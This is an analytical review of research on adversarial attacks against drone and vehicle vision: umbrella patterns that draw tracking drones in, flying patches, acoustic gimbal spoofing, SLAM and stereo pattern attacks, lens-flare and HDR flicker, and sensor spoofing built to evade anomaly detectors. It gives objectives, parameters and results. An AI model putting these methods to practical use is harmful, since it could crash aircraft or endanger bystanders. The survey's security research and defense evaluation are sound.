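The user marks a target on the screen, and the software stores that part of the image as a template. For each new image, a single-object tracking network compares the template with the area around the target's last position. It proposes several boxes, each with a confidence score, and the software keeps the one with the highest score. The controller then flies the drone so that the box stays centered and the same size. Keeping the size constant is the most common way to control following distance, according to *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025).

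The pinhole formula shows the weakness. A person of height S at the starting distance d₀ produces a box fS / d₀ pixels high, where f is the focal length in pixels, and the controller tries to maintain that height. Suppose the network instead draws its box around something of height s. The drone moves until the new box is as high as the old one:

fs / d = fS / d₀, so d = d₀ × s / S

The focal length cancels out, so a better lens does not help. If the drone starts 12 meters from a person 1.7 meters tall, and the network switches to a printed figure half a meter tall, the drone flies to within 12 × 0.5 / 1.7, or about 3.5, meters of the figure. It stops there because the box around the figure has grown as tall as the box around the person was at the start. The drone comes closer only if the network boxes a smaller and smaller part of the scene as the distance falls.

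### An umbrella that draws the drone in

FlyTrap exploits this weakness with a printed umbrella. The attacker, whom the drone is following, opens the umbrella, hides behind it and points it at the camera. Researchers from the University of California, Irvine, presented the attack at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium in February 2026. Earlier physical attacks on trackers had used screens, projectors or sheets of paper, which are hard to use outdoors or hard to see from the air. Many also aimed only to make the tracker lose its target, which an operator can then select again. FlyTrap instead draws the drone closer, and a drone that comes close enough can be caught in a net or knocked down.

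The researchers computed the pattern from videos of people opening umbrellas in front of a drone. Their software rendered the umbrella as the camera would see it from a series of decreasing distances, and adjusted the pattern to work at all of them. Leaving out terms that keep the pattern printable, the objective is:

choose q to minimize the average of ‖bₜ − bₜ*‖ − log cₜ over videos, simulated distances t and viewing conditions

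Here q is the pattern, bₜ is the network's box, bₜ* is the smaller box the attacker wants, and cₜ is the network's confidence, which matters because the controller discards low-confidence boxes. The resulting pattern has details at several scales, so the network locks onto smaller parts of it as the drone approaches and the details become visible.

The team could also add constraints to make the false target look consistent. With these constraints, the box had to have human proportions and shrink gradually, as it would if a person were walking away. Other networks that detect people or estimate their posture also had to agree with the tracker.

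### Results on open-source trackers

The team attacked four trackers with public code: MixFormer, which uses the transformer design common in recent AI models, and three versions of an older tracker called SiamRPN. In white-box digital tests, they scored each pattern by how often it produced a small, confident box on the umbrella, averaged over a range of thresholds. Patterns optimized for a series of distances averaged 53.6 percent, compared with 33.9 percent for patterns without that step and 36.0 percent for a photograph of the target pasted onto the umbrella. With unfamiliar people in unfamiliar places, the multi-distance patterns fell to 34.0 percent and the photographs to 12.6 percent.

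These scores do not convert directly into distances. Xie and colleagues measure the box by area and suggest that halving the area halves the following distance. But halving the area reduces the box's height by only 29 percent, so if the umbrella and the person were the same size, a drone would stop at 71 percent of its original distance.

In the physical white-box tests, an experimenter carried a drone that the team had built, instead of flying it, toward an umbrella printed with an adversarial pattern. Each run started from one of seven distances between 6 and 12 meters and ended when the tracker's box returned to its original size. Patterns optimized for a series of distances brought the drone within half a meter of the umbrella every time, for both trackers tested with them, but patterns without this optimization never did.

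The paper also reports success rates of 86 to 100 percent for reaching 9 meters, the range of a net gun, and 6 meters, the range of a projector attack on the camera. These rates are less informative because some runs started within those distances. The half-meter result is good evidence that the box keeps shrinking as the camera approaches, but it doesn't account for the drone's momentum, tilt and speed limits.

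### Results on commercial drones

The team then flew three commercial drones, with no knowledge of their networks, at a university recreation field. Each made ten flights:

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Came within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | not applicable | not applicable | 6 of 10 |
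| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | not applicable | not applicable | 8 of 10 |

In separate demonstrations, the researchers caught the Mini 4 Pro with a net and struck the HoverAir with the umbrella. During one attack, the Mini 4 Pro's screen showed its tracking box shrinking onto part of the pattern, which is strong evidence for the mechanism. The success rates are less certain, because six successes in ten flights are compatible with a true rate from about 26 to 88 percent.

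Xie and colleagues suspect that the two smaller drones crashed because they lack the Mini 4 Pro's checks on its tracking. The starting distances may matter as much. For the drone to come within half a meter, the Mini 4 Pro's box would have had to shrink to about one twenty-fourth of its starting height, while the other two drones' boxes had to shrink only to a quarter. Obstacle sensors could also make a difference, and the original HoverAir X1 has none (DroneXL, 2026).

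Only one umbrella worked on the commercial drones. Its pattern, computed against MixFormer without the multi-distance step, looks like a standing person. The more elaborate patterns transferred poorly between trackers even in digital tests, scoring an average of 4.0 percent, against 13.1 percent for the simpler ones. The flights show that commercial drones have the same weakness, but the method that worked best on open-source trackers has not yet worked on them.

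As a control, the team opened a plain black umbrella ten times, and none of the drones reacted, so an umbrella alone was not enough. The team tested an ordinary picture of a person only digitally. Since the successful pattern resembles a person, a photograph might also have worked in flight. The flights with commercial drones therefore do not show how much optimizing the pattern contributed.

In videos of printed umbrellas, the attack worked at up to 20 meters, and some patterns had an effect at 30 or 40. In digital tests, it still worked with aiming errors of about 10 degrees but was considerably weaker at 30. Bell writes in *UC Irvine Researchers Expose Critical Security Vulnerability in Autonomous Drones* that the attack can work in various weather and lighting conditions. The paper reports no separate success rates for these conditions, so the main evidence is that the attack worked on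 the days of the tests.

### Defenses and the manufacturers

The team tested three published defenses that look for inconsistencies, adapting the attack to each. PercepGuard checks whether the tracking box moves and changes shape as a person would. On the recorded videos, it raised the alarm for 60.7 percent of unadapted attacks but only 2.8 percent of adapted ones. VOGUES compares the tracker with a person detector and a posture estimator. Adapting the attack reduced its alarm rate from 88.8 to 52.4 percent. It also raised the alarm for 66.3 percent of ordinary umbrellas, so an operator could hardly use it to tell an attack from an ordinary umbrella. VisionGuard looks for abrupt movements of the drone itself. In a simulation, it missed the attack at every setting, but that test used only one attack sequence.

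Xie and colleagues knew of no adversarial training or certified robustness method designed for single-object trackers. They reported the vulnerability to DJI and HoverAir before publication. DroneXL asked DJI for comment in February 2026. Its article does not report a reply from either company or a fix, and neither does Magill's *The $20 Counter-Drone Tool You Probably Already Own* (2026), a March interview with the researchers.

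Alfred Chen, who led the research, told Magill that the attack could help suspects escape the police, but could also protect people from stalkers who follow them with drones.

### Patterns carried by another drone

FlyTrap works only if the person the drone is following cooperates. In 2023, a German team studied an attack by an outsider, who would fly a second drone carrying an adversarial patch in front of the first drone's camera. The targeted drone ran PULP-Frontnet, a small public network that estimates a person's position directly from a low-resolution image instead of drawing a box around them. If the network places the person a meter to the left of their true position, the drone moves to follow that estimate.

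Hanfeld, Höhne and colleagues (2023), in *Flying Adversarial Patches*, optimized the pattern q together with the positions at which it should appear. For each false position pₖ that the attacker might want the network to report, they looked for a placement Tₖ, meaning the patch's location and size in the image:

minimize over q and T₁, …, T_K: the average over images x of Σₖ ‖pₖ − f(place(x, q, Tₖ))‖

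Here f is the network, and "place" pastes the patch into the image. The attacker can then steer the victim by moving the second drone between these placements, without changing the pattern. Optimizing the pattern and placements together with gradient steps sometimes led to poor placements. Adding random restarts for the placements reduced the error by 42 percent but took about 30 times as long. A single patch worked well for up to about four false positions. All of these tests were digital and used stored images.

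In a follow-up, *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches*, Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues (2023) put the patches on a real drone. They mounted two patterns back to back so the drone could switch between them by turning around. In small-scale white-box flight tests, the attacking drone tried to lead the victim along a smooth curve reaching half a meter to either side of the center.

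The victim was on average 0.57 meters from this curve with only a person to follow, 0.47 meters with only the attacking drone present, and 0.34 meters with both. The last figure was partly luck, because the victim went back to following the person in the second half of that flight and the person happened to lead it closer to the curve. If the curve was a sine wave, a drone hovering at its center would have averaged about 0.32 meters from it. The tests show that a flying patch can divert the victim, but they are weak evidence for the "full control" the researchers describe. Drag from the patch also kept the attacking drone slow. FlyTrap later provided stronger physical evidence, outdoors and against commercial networks, with the pattern carried by a person instead of a drone.

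### Sound that moves the camera

In *Banshee*, Li, Brewington and colleagues (2026) made a drone follow the wrong person without putting any pattern in the scene. Many drones carry their camera on a gimbal, a motorized mount that keeps the view steady. A gyroscope measures rotation, and the motors turn the camera the other way to cancel it. Sound at the right pitch makes the tiny vibrating mass inside the gyroscope oscillate, so the sensor registers rotation that isn't happening. The motors correct for this false rotation and swing the camera off target.

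Turning the camera moves everything in the image together. With the illustrative focal length of 3,000 pixels, one degree of rotation shifts the view by 3,000 × tan 1°, or 52 pixels. A person 10 meters away who walks across the view at 1.5 meters per second moves only 15 pixels between images taken at 30 per second. Trackers rely on the target moving little between images and search near its last position. If the camera swings so that another person appears near that position, the tracker may follow that person instead.

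The attack software runs its own imitation of the tracker, and repeatedly chooses a camera rotation speed ω within the limits of what the sound can produce:

minimize over ω: the average of Σᵢ distance(bᵢ, b′ᵢ) over predicted movements

Here bᵢ is the predicted tracking box in image i, and b′ᵢ is the box around the other person. Every image shows the scene as it really is, so there are no suspicious patterns for a defense to detect.

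In simulated attacks across five trackers and two gimbals, the tracker switched to the wrong target in 75.0 percent of trials, and either switched or lost the target in 93.6 percent. Some of the losses may be due to unreliable tracking rather than the attack, since one tracker, SORT, lost its target in 75 percent of simulated trials in gusty wind with no attack. SORT never switched to the other person in those trials, so the switching rate is better evidence of the attack's effect.

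Trackers that recognize a target's appearance generally switched targets more often than those that rely on its motion. Li and colleagues suggest that recognizing people helped these trackers find the wrong person, where a simpler tracker would lose its target. Doubling the camera's frame rate to 60 images per second reduced the attack's success rate, because the view shifts less between images.

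The attack made the tracker switch or lose its target in 95.5 percent of 110 physical trials, but 100 of those trials took place on a bench. In the other ten, an industrial drone hovered about 5 meters up while running its own tracking software, which the attackers had no access to. It switched targets in six trials and lost the target in two. For these flights, the team attached the sound source and a motion sensor to the gimbal. The attack also worked with sound sent through the air from a loudspeaker about 10 centimeters from the gimbal, but only on the bench. It has not been tested from a distance on a flying drone.

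The conference's reviewers also questioned whether other gimbals would respond the same way. The team reported the problem to the manufacturer and, at its request, did not name the drone. Proposed remedies include soundproofing the gyroscope, limiting how fast the gimbal can turn, and comparing the gyroscope's readings with the motion visible in the images.

### What carries over to larger aircraft

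The results apply most directly to other drones that follow people, including those the police use. Bell quotes Shaoyuan Xie, FlyTrap's lead author, as saying that the use of such drones in public or in law enforcement "should be reconsidered". The team did not test police drones, some of which carry powerful zoom lenses. A lens with ten times the focal length makes an umbrella at 120 meters look as large as it does at 12 meters without zoom, so distance alone would not protect such a drone. But the drone would have to fly much farther before anyone could reach it with a net.

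Landing and taxiing systems do not try to keep a box at a constant size, so a shrinking box would not draw them toward an object in the same way. Collision avoidance is a closer parallel, because software can estimate the time to collision from how fast an intruder's box grows. A pattern that stopped the box from growing would make an approaching aircraft seem to keep its distance, but it would have to work while the intruder was only a few pixels wide in the image. Larger aircraft usually carry other sensors that could expose the error.

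The gimbal attack has no direct equivalent for a camera fixed to the airframe, such as TaxiNet's wing-mounted camera. Larger aircraft with stabilized cameras could be vulnerable in principle, but the attack in the flight tests relied on a device attached to the camera mount. If someone could attach such a device to an airliner, maintenance security would already have failed.

FlyTrap computed a pattern on a public network, and it misled three products whose networks the researchers had never seen. This result is more relevant to aircraft manufacturers because it means that keeping a network secret is weak protection. The pattern may have transferred because it looked like what all three drones were built to follow. The equivalent for a runway detector would be a surface that looks like a runway, which an attacker might find without optimizing anything.

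## Can patterns and light mislead cameras used for navigation?

Camera navigation estimates the drone's own position, and the calculation treats most of the scene as stationary. Moving pictures, repeating stripes and bright lights can disrupt it. In real flight, researchers have used light to stop one model of commercial drone and push it off course. Nearly all the other results come from altered recordings, simulators or cameras on a bench. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published any of these attacks on a crewed or large aircraft, although Daedalean's helicopter flight showed that such aircraft can navigate by camera.

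### How one bad image becomes a wrong position

Visual odometry estimates movement from successive images. Software picks out distinctive points, such as the corners of a window, finds the same points in the next image, and calculates which camera movement would explain the shifts. Some newer systems use a network to estimate the movement directly from a pair of images. Adding up the movements gives the position. Write tₖ for the movement between images k − 1 and k along the camera's own axes, and Rₖ for the camera's estimated orientation at that moment:

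pₙ = p₀ + Σₖ Rₖtₖ

Each error carries over into every later position estimate. Errors in orientation do the most harm because they also change the direction of every later movement in the estimate. Suppose a drone flies at 10 meters per second and takes 20 images per second, so that it moves half a meter between images. If one image adds an error of 1 degree to the heading, the estimated position will be about 10 meters too far to one side a minute later, even if no other image adds an error. If every image adds an error of just 0.01 degrees in the same direction, the estimate will be 63 meters off after a minute. Errors of the same size that fall randomly to the left or right would typically add up to only 2 meters, so a small, steady bias is much more useful to an attacker than random noise.

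Visual SLAM (simultaneous localization and mapping) limits this drift by building a map while locating the camera in it. ORB-SLAM3, a widely used open-source program, has three main stages. Tracking matches points from image to image to follow the camera's movement. Local mapping calculates and keeps refining the three-dimensional positions of those points. Loop closure detects when the camera returns to a place it has seen before and corrects the drift built up since.

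Loop closure can also introduce errors. If the software mistakes one place for another, it joins the two on the map and distorts everything between them. *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation* (Malone, Claxton and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work in which a highly textured patch caused such false closures in ORB-SLAM.

When the software cannot match enough points, it loses tracking and stops giving a position. The drone can at least detect this and hover, land or switch to another sensor.

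### Patterns that disturb motion estimates

Nemcovsky, Jacoby and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Passive Patch Adversarial Attacks on Visual Odometry Systems*, designed a patch to be placed in the scene to mislead a network that estimates motion. They optimized one pattern to work across a set of images, tested it on synthetic drone navigation data that included closed-loop runs, and reported a comparable weakness in real data. Gkeka, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on CNN-based SLAM Algorithms*, report that the attack was white-box and that the real images came from a drone in an indoor arena. This is good evidence that a fixed pattern can increase the error in estimated motion, but it does not show that one has diverted a real drone.

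Later work extended the idea to SLAM. In 2024, Chen, Wang and colleagues reported in *Adversary is on the Road* that an inconspicuous patch could alter both the estimated position and the map. In *DAP*, Zhang and Mori made the content of a patch move steadily in one direction, which caused large errors in simulation.

Gkeka and colleagues attacked GCN-SLAM, which uses a network to pick out distinctive points in each image and conventional software for the rest. In a black-box, entirely digital attack, they computed FGSM perturbations against an unrelated photo-classification network, added them to indoor video recordings, and ran GCN-SLAM on the result. In a recording of a whole room, GCN-SLAM lost track of the camera in 76 percent of images at ε = 0.05, compared with none before the attack. In a recording of a cluttered desk, it never lost track, even at ε = 0.30. The desk offered plenty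 of distinctive points, and the camera moved little between images.

The errors also built up over time. In another room recording, the average position error rose from 0.16 to 0.63 meters at ε = 0.10. Attacking only 39 percent of the images, chosen because the software was already taking longer than usual to process the scene, still produced an error of 0.61 meters. Much of the increase came well after the attacked stretches, so a monitor that checks the current image for faults could find nothing while the position error grows.

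These results are less convincing evidence of a targeted weakness than they may seem, because Gkeka and colleagues report no comparison with random noise of the same strength, and the perturbations came from a network built for a different task. They attribute the failures to noise that differs from image to image and scatters the points the software tries to match, but random noise might do the same. A printed pattern could not reproduce this effect because it stays the same across images. The attack also disrupted a second program, DXSLAM, but even without an attack, DXSLAM lost track of more than half the images in two of the four recordings.

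The cameras that made these recordings also measured depth. When the researchers perturbed the depth images, GCN-SLAM could not calculate a single position. An attacker would need access to the data to do this, but the result shows how heavily such a system depends on its depth measurements.

An aircraft can also find its position by comparing the current view with stored images of known places, a method called visual place recognition. Digital attacks on this method are at an early stage. *Adversarial Attacks on Robot Localization Systems via Deep Feature Perturbation* (2026) targets systems that compress image features to search a large collection quickly. Malone and colleagues altered the features directly, without producing an altered image, and studied how much an attack detector would help. In their simulations, a robot chose between two speeds, one of which made attacks much more likely.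 A detector that caught 75 percent of attacks and raised a false alarm on 25 percent of clean images roughly halved the average position error. The detector was also simulated, and the benefit depended on the robot being able to avoid attacks by changing its behavior, which an aircraft might not be able to do.

### Stripes that move an obstacle

A stereo camera has two lenses side by side and calculates distance from the difference between their images. An object appears at a slightly different horizontal position in each, and this difference, the disparity, shrinks as the object gets farther away. With f for the focal length in pixels and b for the distance between the lenses:

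distance = fb / disparity

If the focal length is 600 pixels and the lenses are 10 centimeters apart, fb is 60, and an obstacle 10 meters away has a disparity of 6 pixels. To measure this disparity, the software must match each point in the left image with the same point in the right image. If the obstacle has stripes that repeat every 3 pixels, several matches look equally good. A match that is off by one stripe gives a disparity of either 3 pixels, which puts the obstacle at 20 meters, or 9 pixels, which puts it at 6.7 meters. The first error is larger, at 10 meters rather than 3.3, because distance changes faster as disparity approaches zero.

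Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, used simple repeating patterns to mislead stereo cameras. On the ZED2, a commercial model, they made obstacles appear up to 20 meters farther away or 12 meters closer. They trace the weakness to how stereo cameras sample pixels and are calibrated. The weakness affected two conventional matching algorithms, three neural networks and a system that combines stereo images with lidar, so replacing the conventional software with a network would not remove it.

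University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes physical tests with a car. The team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, which made part of it seem closer to the car behind. In a real-world driving setup, half a second of the attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used self-driving program. The team also tested the attack at up to 40 kilometers per hour in a driving simulator. The university says drones could make the same mistake, but describes no drone test.

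Regularly spaced objects such as fence slats can cause the error without an attacker. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, told the university that this makes the error "a safety problem". Drone makers can also run a simple first test by flying toward ordinary fences and striped walls before building any attack.

Repetition alone does not always mislead the software. *DepthVanish* (2025) tested a simple repeated patch, which the software placed at 7.1 meters when the true distance was 7 meters. One likely reason is that the patch's edges match in only one place and can help the software resolve the rest. The paper's own attack optimizes the intervals within the pattern. The Florida team reported that a small, well-placed pattern could be enough, so the outcome probably depends on the algorithm and the pattern. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) describes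 tests in which a ground vehicle with stereo cameras drove toward printed patches. The vehicle had no lidar, so the researchers compared the attacked depth with another estimate instead of a direct measurement.

Bhupathiraju and colleagues found existing defenses ineffective and proposed checking the similarity scores of competing matches. If several matches score almost equally well, the software can treat the distance as unreliable.

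Stereo attacks matter most for small drones avoiding nearby obstacles. With the example camera, an object 100 meters away has a disparity of only 0.6 pixels, so a matching error of half a pixel could place it anywhere from about 55 to 600 meters away. An airliner would therefore need another way to measure the distance to an obstacle, even without an attack.

### A projected video that creates false motion

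If everything a camera sees moves down, the camera is probably moving up. Ebine, Nomoto and colleagues (2025) exploited this inference in an attack called Phantom Path, presented at a USENIX symposium on vehicle security. They projected a moving, high-contrast video in front of a camera running ORB-SLAM3. The software tracked points in the video as if they were fixed to the surroundings, so it attributed their motion to the camera. The optics worked normally. ORB-SLAM3 picks out points with hand-written rules, so the attack did not rely on a trained network.

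The researchers first kept the camera still, in a simulator and then in a real room, and played the video for 30 seconds. The table gives the false change in position for the video that contained the most trackable points:

| Distance to screen | Simulated camera | Real camera, noon | Real camera, night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 m | 125 m | 231 m | 228 m |
| 1.0 m | 97 m | 200 m | 195 m |
| 1.1 m | 81 m | 177 m | 175 m |
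| 1.2 m | 13 m (tracking lost) | 162 m | 155 m |
| 1.3 m | 18 m (tracking lost) | 152 m | 145 m |

The largest error, 252 meters, came from a different video, shown at night on a screen 0.8 meters from the real camera. Over 30 seconds, that is a false speed of 8.4 meters per second for a stationary camera. The speed is more informative than the distance because a longer video might have produced a larger error.

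The size of the error depended on how much of the camera's view the screen filled, and room lighting made little difference. In the simulator, the effect of this video dropped sharply when the screen covered less than about half the view, because the software could use the rest of the scene. Another video still produced an error of 93 meters at 46 percent coverage, so the limit is not exact. Ebine and colleagues attribute the larger errors with the real camera to the screen filling more of its view. A checkerboard video failed completely in the real room because ORB-SLAM3 could not find the points it needed to start.

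The attack was tested in flight only on a simulated drone. The drone took off in a virtual warehouse toward a 12-meter-wide screen, following a route 3 meters above the floor. The video on the screen made the software overestimate the drone's height, so the controller brought it down. The paper reports a deviation of about 70 meters below the starting point, but the drone had started on the floor, so the simulation must have let it pass through. A real drone would have crashed after descending 3 meters. The direction of the error is therefore useful, but its size means little. The simulation also used a simplified model of flight and no other sensors to correct the position.

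Ebine and colleagues consider the attack unlikely to work outdoors, partly because ORB-SLAM3 is less accurate there and drones are unlikely to depend on it. The size of the picture is another obstacle. From a height of 100 meters, a downward-facing camera with a view 60 degrees wide covers ground about 115 meters wide. A picture with the same proportions as the view would have to be about 82 meters wide to fill half its area.

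Many drones hold their position with a small downward-facing camera that measures how the ground appears to move. *DoubleStar* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2021) credits Davidson and colleagues with the first continuous control of a drone by deceiving this camera. That attack, published in 2016, worked on a real drone indoors from up to 3 meters away.

### Two lights that become one obstacle

Zhou and colleagues wanted to control a drone from farther away, so they attacked the stereo cameras it uses to avoid obstacles. They aimed two lights at the drone so that a different light looked brighter to each lens. The software matched the two bright spots as if they were one object. Because the lights were some distance apart, the disparity between the two images was much too large, and the drone detected an obstacle much closer than either light.

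A second version used lens flare. Some light from a bright source reflects back and forth between the glass surfaces of a lens before reaching the sensor, where it forms a faint colored spot on the opposite side of the image center. Anti-reflection coatings reduce these reflections but don't eliminate them. When the lights were suitably arranged, the software matched the flare spots in the two images and again calculated a false distance.

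The researchers tested the black-box attack outdoors on a DJI Phantom 4 Pro V2, a drone released in 2018. In range tests, the attack could create a false obstacle near enough to trigger the drone's avoidance system from up to 13 meters away at night and about 7 meters by day. In one flight, the drone stopped in front of a nonexistent obstacle while the pilot was commanding it forward. In another, the lights made the drone drift off its path while it was following someone in DJI's ActiveTrack mode. The researchers also made it shake from side to side by moving the false obstacle. They present these flights as demonstrations and give no success rate, so the flights are strong evidence that the attack can work but only weak evidence of how often it does.

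Daylight reduced the range because it made the added light less prominent and because the camera's automatic exposure darkened the whole image, which hid the faint flare spots. The daytime tests took place at 4,000 lux, about the brightness of an overcast day. The attack could fail in stronger light, such as direct sunlight, which can be 25 times as bright.

At night, the attack worked from up to about 45 degrees to the side at distances of 3 to 6 meters. The camera's view extends only 30 degrees to each side, but the attack can work from outside it because light from there can still enter the lens and cause flare. The usable angle generally narrowed with distance, and the attacker had to keep the lights pointed at the drone as it moved. In the snow, rain and wind flights, the drone flew at 1 meter per second and at heights of 2 to 3 meters. Zhou and colleagues say the attack can fail when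 a drone flies fast or high.

The researchers also tested a depth camera that projects an infrared pattern onto the scene and combines those measurements with stereo matching. The false obstacle remained, probably because the bright light washed out the infrared pattern. This is a limited test of sensor fusion, since the same light affected both measurements. They acknowledge that lidar or radar might defeat the attack.

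Simple optical fixes have drawbacks. Polarizing filters did not stop light aimed directly into the lens. A lens hood blocks flare only from sources outside the camera's view, and it narrows that view. Software could look for saturated pixels, but the sun and ordinary lamps would trigger false alarms. The 2026 stereo study shows that newer matching networks still make false matches, although it used patterns instead of lights aimed into the lens.

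### Flashes between exposures

Many cameras take several exposures for each picture. A short one preserves detail in bright areas and a long one in dark areas, and the camera merges them into a single high-dynamic-range (HDR) image. This works only if the lighting stays the same throughout. Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, used a pulsed light to violate that condition. The extra light reaching exposure i is roughly:

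Qᵢ ∝ (1 / r²) × (time for which the pulses overlap exposure i)

Here r is the distance from the light to the camera. A long exposure usually catches more of the pulses than a short one, so the exposures give different estimates of the scene's brightness. When the camera merges the exposures, the final image can be darker than it would have been without the added light.

The response varied greatly among the cameras. On an iPhone 16 Pro, 50 percent of the images taken during the attack were at least 80 percent darker than images taken under steady light, and 25 percent were that much darker than images taken under randomly timed flashes. On a Wyze security camera, the share was about 34 percent in both comparisons. The Wyze camera also switched on its own low-visibility lighting in all ten trials with the attack and in none of the 20 trials with steady or random light, which is strong evidence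 that timing mattered for that camera. Several other cameras produced brighter images. One camera that was not using HDR also darkened by at least half in more than a quarter of its images, so HDR's merging of exposures cannot explain every failure.

The attack weakened quickly with distance, poorer aim and brighter surroundings. On the iPhone, the typical change in brightness fell by nearly four-fifths as the light moved from 2 to 8 meters away, and by about three-quarters when the light pointed 30 degrees off target. Raising the background lighting from darkness to 27 lux, about as bright as a floodlit aircraft stand, cut the change by 90 percent. In simulated daylight, the effect stayed below about 8 percent even at the closest settings.

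The most realistic test used a parked car running OpenPilot, with the light 3 meters in front of the camera. In 23 percent of images, the area around a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness. A pedestrian and a speed-limit sign became brighter, with glare around them. OpenPilot's screen stopped showing whether the path was clear or blocked, but the researchers did not examine what the driving software had detected.

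The study included no tests on drones or aircraft. A landing camera at night does record bright lights against dark ground, the kind of contrast HDR is designed for. But a light 300 meters away delivers one ten-thousandth as much light to the lens as the same light at 3 meters, assuming the beam spreads equally in both cases. Ordinary LEDs may be a more practical concern, because some flicker and can disturb HDR images in a similar way. Many airports now use LED lighting, so manufacturers could test for this during normal night approaches.

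Domeke and colleagues also tested a defense that discards any exposure much brighter or darker than expected, then merges the rest. It found the corrupted exposure in all 756 simulated night scenes and reduced the typical brightness error from 60 to 13 percent. The test corrupted only the long exposure, which made the task easier. The prototype also added 109 milliseconds per image, which is too slow for a camera that takes 30 images per second.

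Lasers raise a different problem because their narrow beams stay concentrated over much longer distances. Pilots already report laser strikes on aircraft, but the laser experiments on vision networks mostly involve road vehicles. In Vanderbilt University's *Blinded by the Beam* (2026), fixed laser patterns reduced object recognition and disrupted the combination of camera and lidar data. A small onboard computer detected the patterns with more than 90 percent accuracy, but an attacker could try types of pattern that the study didn't cover.

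### False images from inside the system

An attacker who controls the video itself does not depend on daylight, distance or aim, but other sensors still show what the aircraft is actually doing. In *Stealthy Perception-based Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Khazraei, Meng and Pajic (2023) studied how an attacker could keep the video and the other sensor data consistent. In their simulations, a drone used a downward-facing camera to follow a moving ground vehicle or land on it. Conventional software found a square marker on the vehicle and calculated the drone's relative position from the marker's place and size in the image.

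Anomaly detectors on such drones predict what the sensors should report next and calculate the residual, which is the difference between the measurements and the best-fitting estimate. They raise an alarm if the residual is too large. *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (2026) traces the idea of evading these tests to research on power grids, where coordinated false readings distorted the estimate of the grid's state without increasing the residual.

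The same approach works on a drone only if the false story obeys the laws of flight. Let x̂ₜ be the attacker's estimate of the drone's true state at time t, including its position, speed and tilt. Let uₜ be the motor commands, F the equations that predict the next state, and sₜ the gap between the true state and the one the attacker wants the drone to report. The gap has to grow like this:

sₜ₊₁ = F(x̂ₜ, uₜ) − F(x̂ₜ − sₜ, uₜ)

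The first term predicts where the real drone will go. The second predicts where an imaginary drone would go if it started from the false state and received the same commands. The attacker changes the sensor readings to match what the imaginary drone would measure, and redraws the marker where that drone's camera would see it. The readings are then consistent with each other and with the commands.

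A tiny initial error can send a drone off course because the error grows during flight. If a hovering drone is tilted by 0.01 radians (about half a degree) while its sensors indicate that it is level, it accelerates sideways at about 0.1 meters per second squared. After eight seconds, it has moved about 3 meters without any jump in its reported position.

In the simulations, the attack moved the drone as much as 3 meters off course while it followed the vehicle, and 1 meter away from the marker during landing. In each case, the vehicle then left the camera's view. The researchers tested two detectors, one based on the size of the residual and the other on a trained network. Both were set to give false alarms 1 percent of the time, and over ten runs of each task, the alarm rate during the attack stayed at about 1 percent. When the attack started with an error ten times as large as the largest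 one that went unnoticed, the alarm rate rose to between 26 and 79 percent, depending on the task and detector. The attacker therefore had to move the drone off course more slowly to avoid detection.

This attack requires far more access than one that uses a projector or a printed pattern. The attacker must read the camera images and the other sensor data as they arrive, replace both before they reach the controller, and have a good model of how the drone flies. A drone that sends its video elsewhere for processing exposes a radio link as well as its onboard systems. The study assumes the attacker has already broken in and does not examine how difficult that would be.

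Altering only the video was not enough, because the GPS and motion sensors still measured the drone's real movement. In one of the two tasks, the residual detector's alarm rate reached 79 percent at a deviation of 0.4 meters and 100 percent at 0.6 meters.

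## How close do the experiments come to real flight conditions?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an attack on the vision network of an aircraft in service. Researchers have tested attacks on small drones in flight, but they have tested attacks on landing and taxiing networks only on stored images and in simulators.

### A ladder of realism

In the least realistic experiments, researchers change pixels in stored images. This isolates the network and allows thousands of quick tests, but it leaves out the lens, the printer and the aircraft's response. A simulator includes the aircraft's response, but its scenery is computer-generated. A printed pattern on the ground adds the effects of ink, sunlight and a real camera. A flight test adds vibration, wind and the limits of real flight controls. An operational aircraft, the most realistic setting, adds a crew, other sensors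 and airport procedures.

A more realistic test does not always cover everything that a less realistic one does. A printed pattern in front of a handheld camera tests the printing and the lens but not the closed loop, which a simulator does test. The label "physical" also covers tests on scale models. *Environmental Matching Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection* (2024) put a two-centimeter patch on the roof of a model car and photographed the car on grass and sand, to represent a real car seen by a drone 30 to 60 meters up. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* also used scaled-down physical tests. A scale model can reproduce the size of a car in the image, but not the air between the car and the camera or the movement of the drone.

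Cost is one reason flight tests are rare. For *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) filmed printed patches on real cars from above, but left out some combinations of lighting and motion, partly because of the cost of civil aviation approval and staff.

The table gives the most realistic attack for each function:

| Function | Highest rung | Study | What the test left out |
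|---|---|---|---|
| Runway detection | Stored images | *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection* | Real objects, a moving aircraft |
| Centerline tracking | Simulation | Julian and colleagues | Real scenery; the attack changed pixels directly |
| Intruder detection | None | Nearest: Adhikari and colleagues, stored images of parked aircraft | Any view from an aircraft's collision-avoidance camera |
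| Spotting ground vehicles | Printed pattern | Du and colleagues | A drone steered by the network |
| Following a target | Flight test | Xie and colleagues | Large aircraft, long distances |
| Avoiding obstacles | Flight test | Zhou and colleagues | Fast flight, direct sunlight |
| Holding position | Flight test, indoors | Davidson and colleagues | Distances beyond 3 meters |
| Mapping and locating the drone | Simulated flight, plus a stationary real camera | Ebine and colleagues | Real flight, other sensors |

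Intruder detection has been tested under more realistic conditions without an attacker than with one, since Kapoor and colleagues flew ViSafe against real drones. The Tesla sticker test used a real car, so it came much closer to real operating conditions than any published taxiing experiment.

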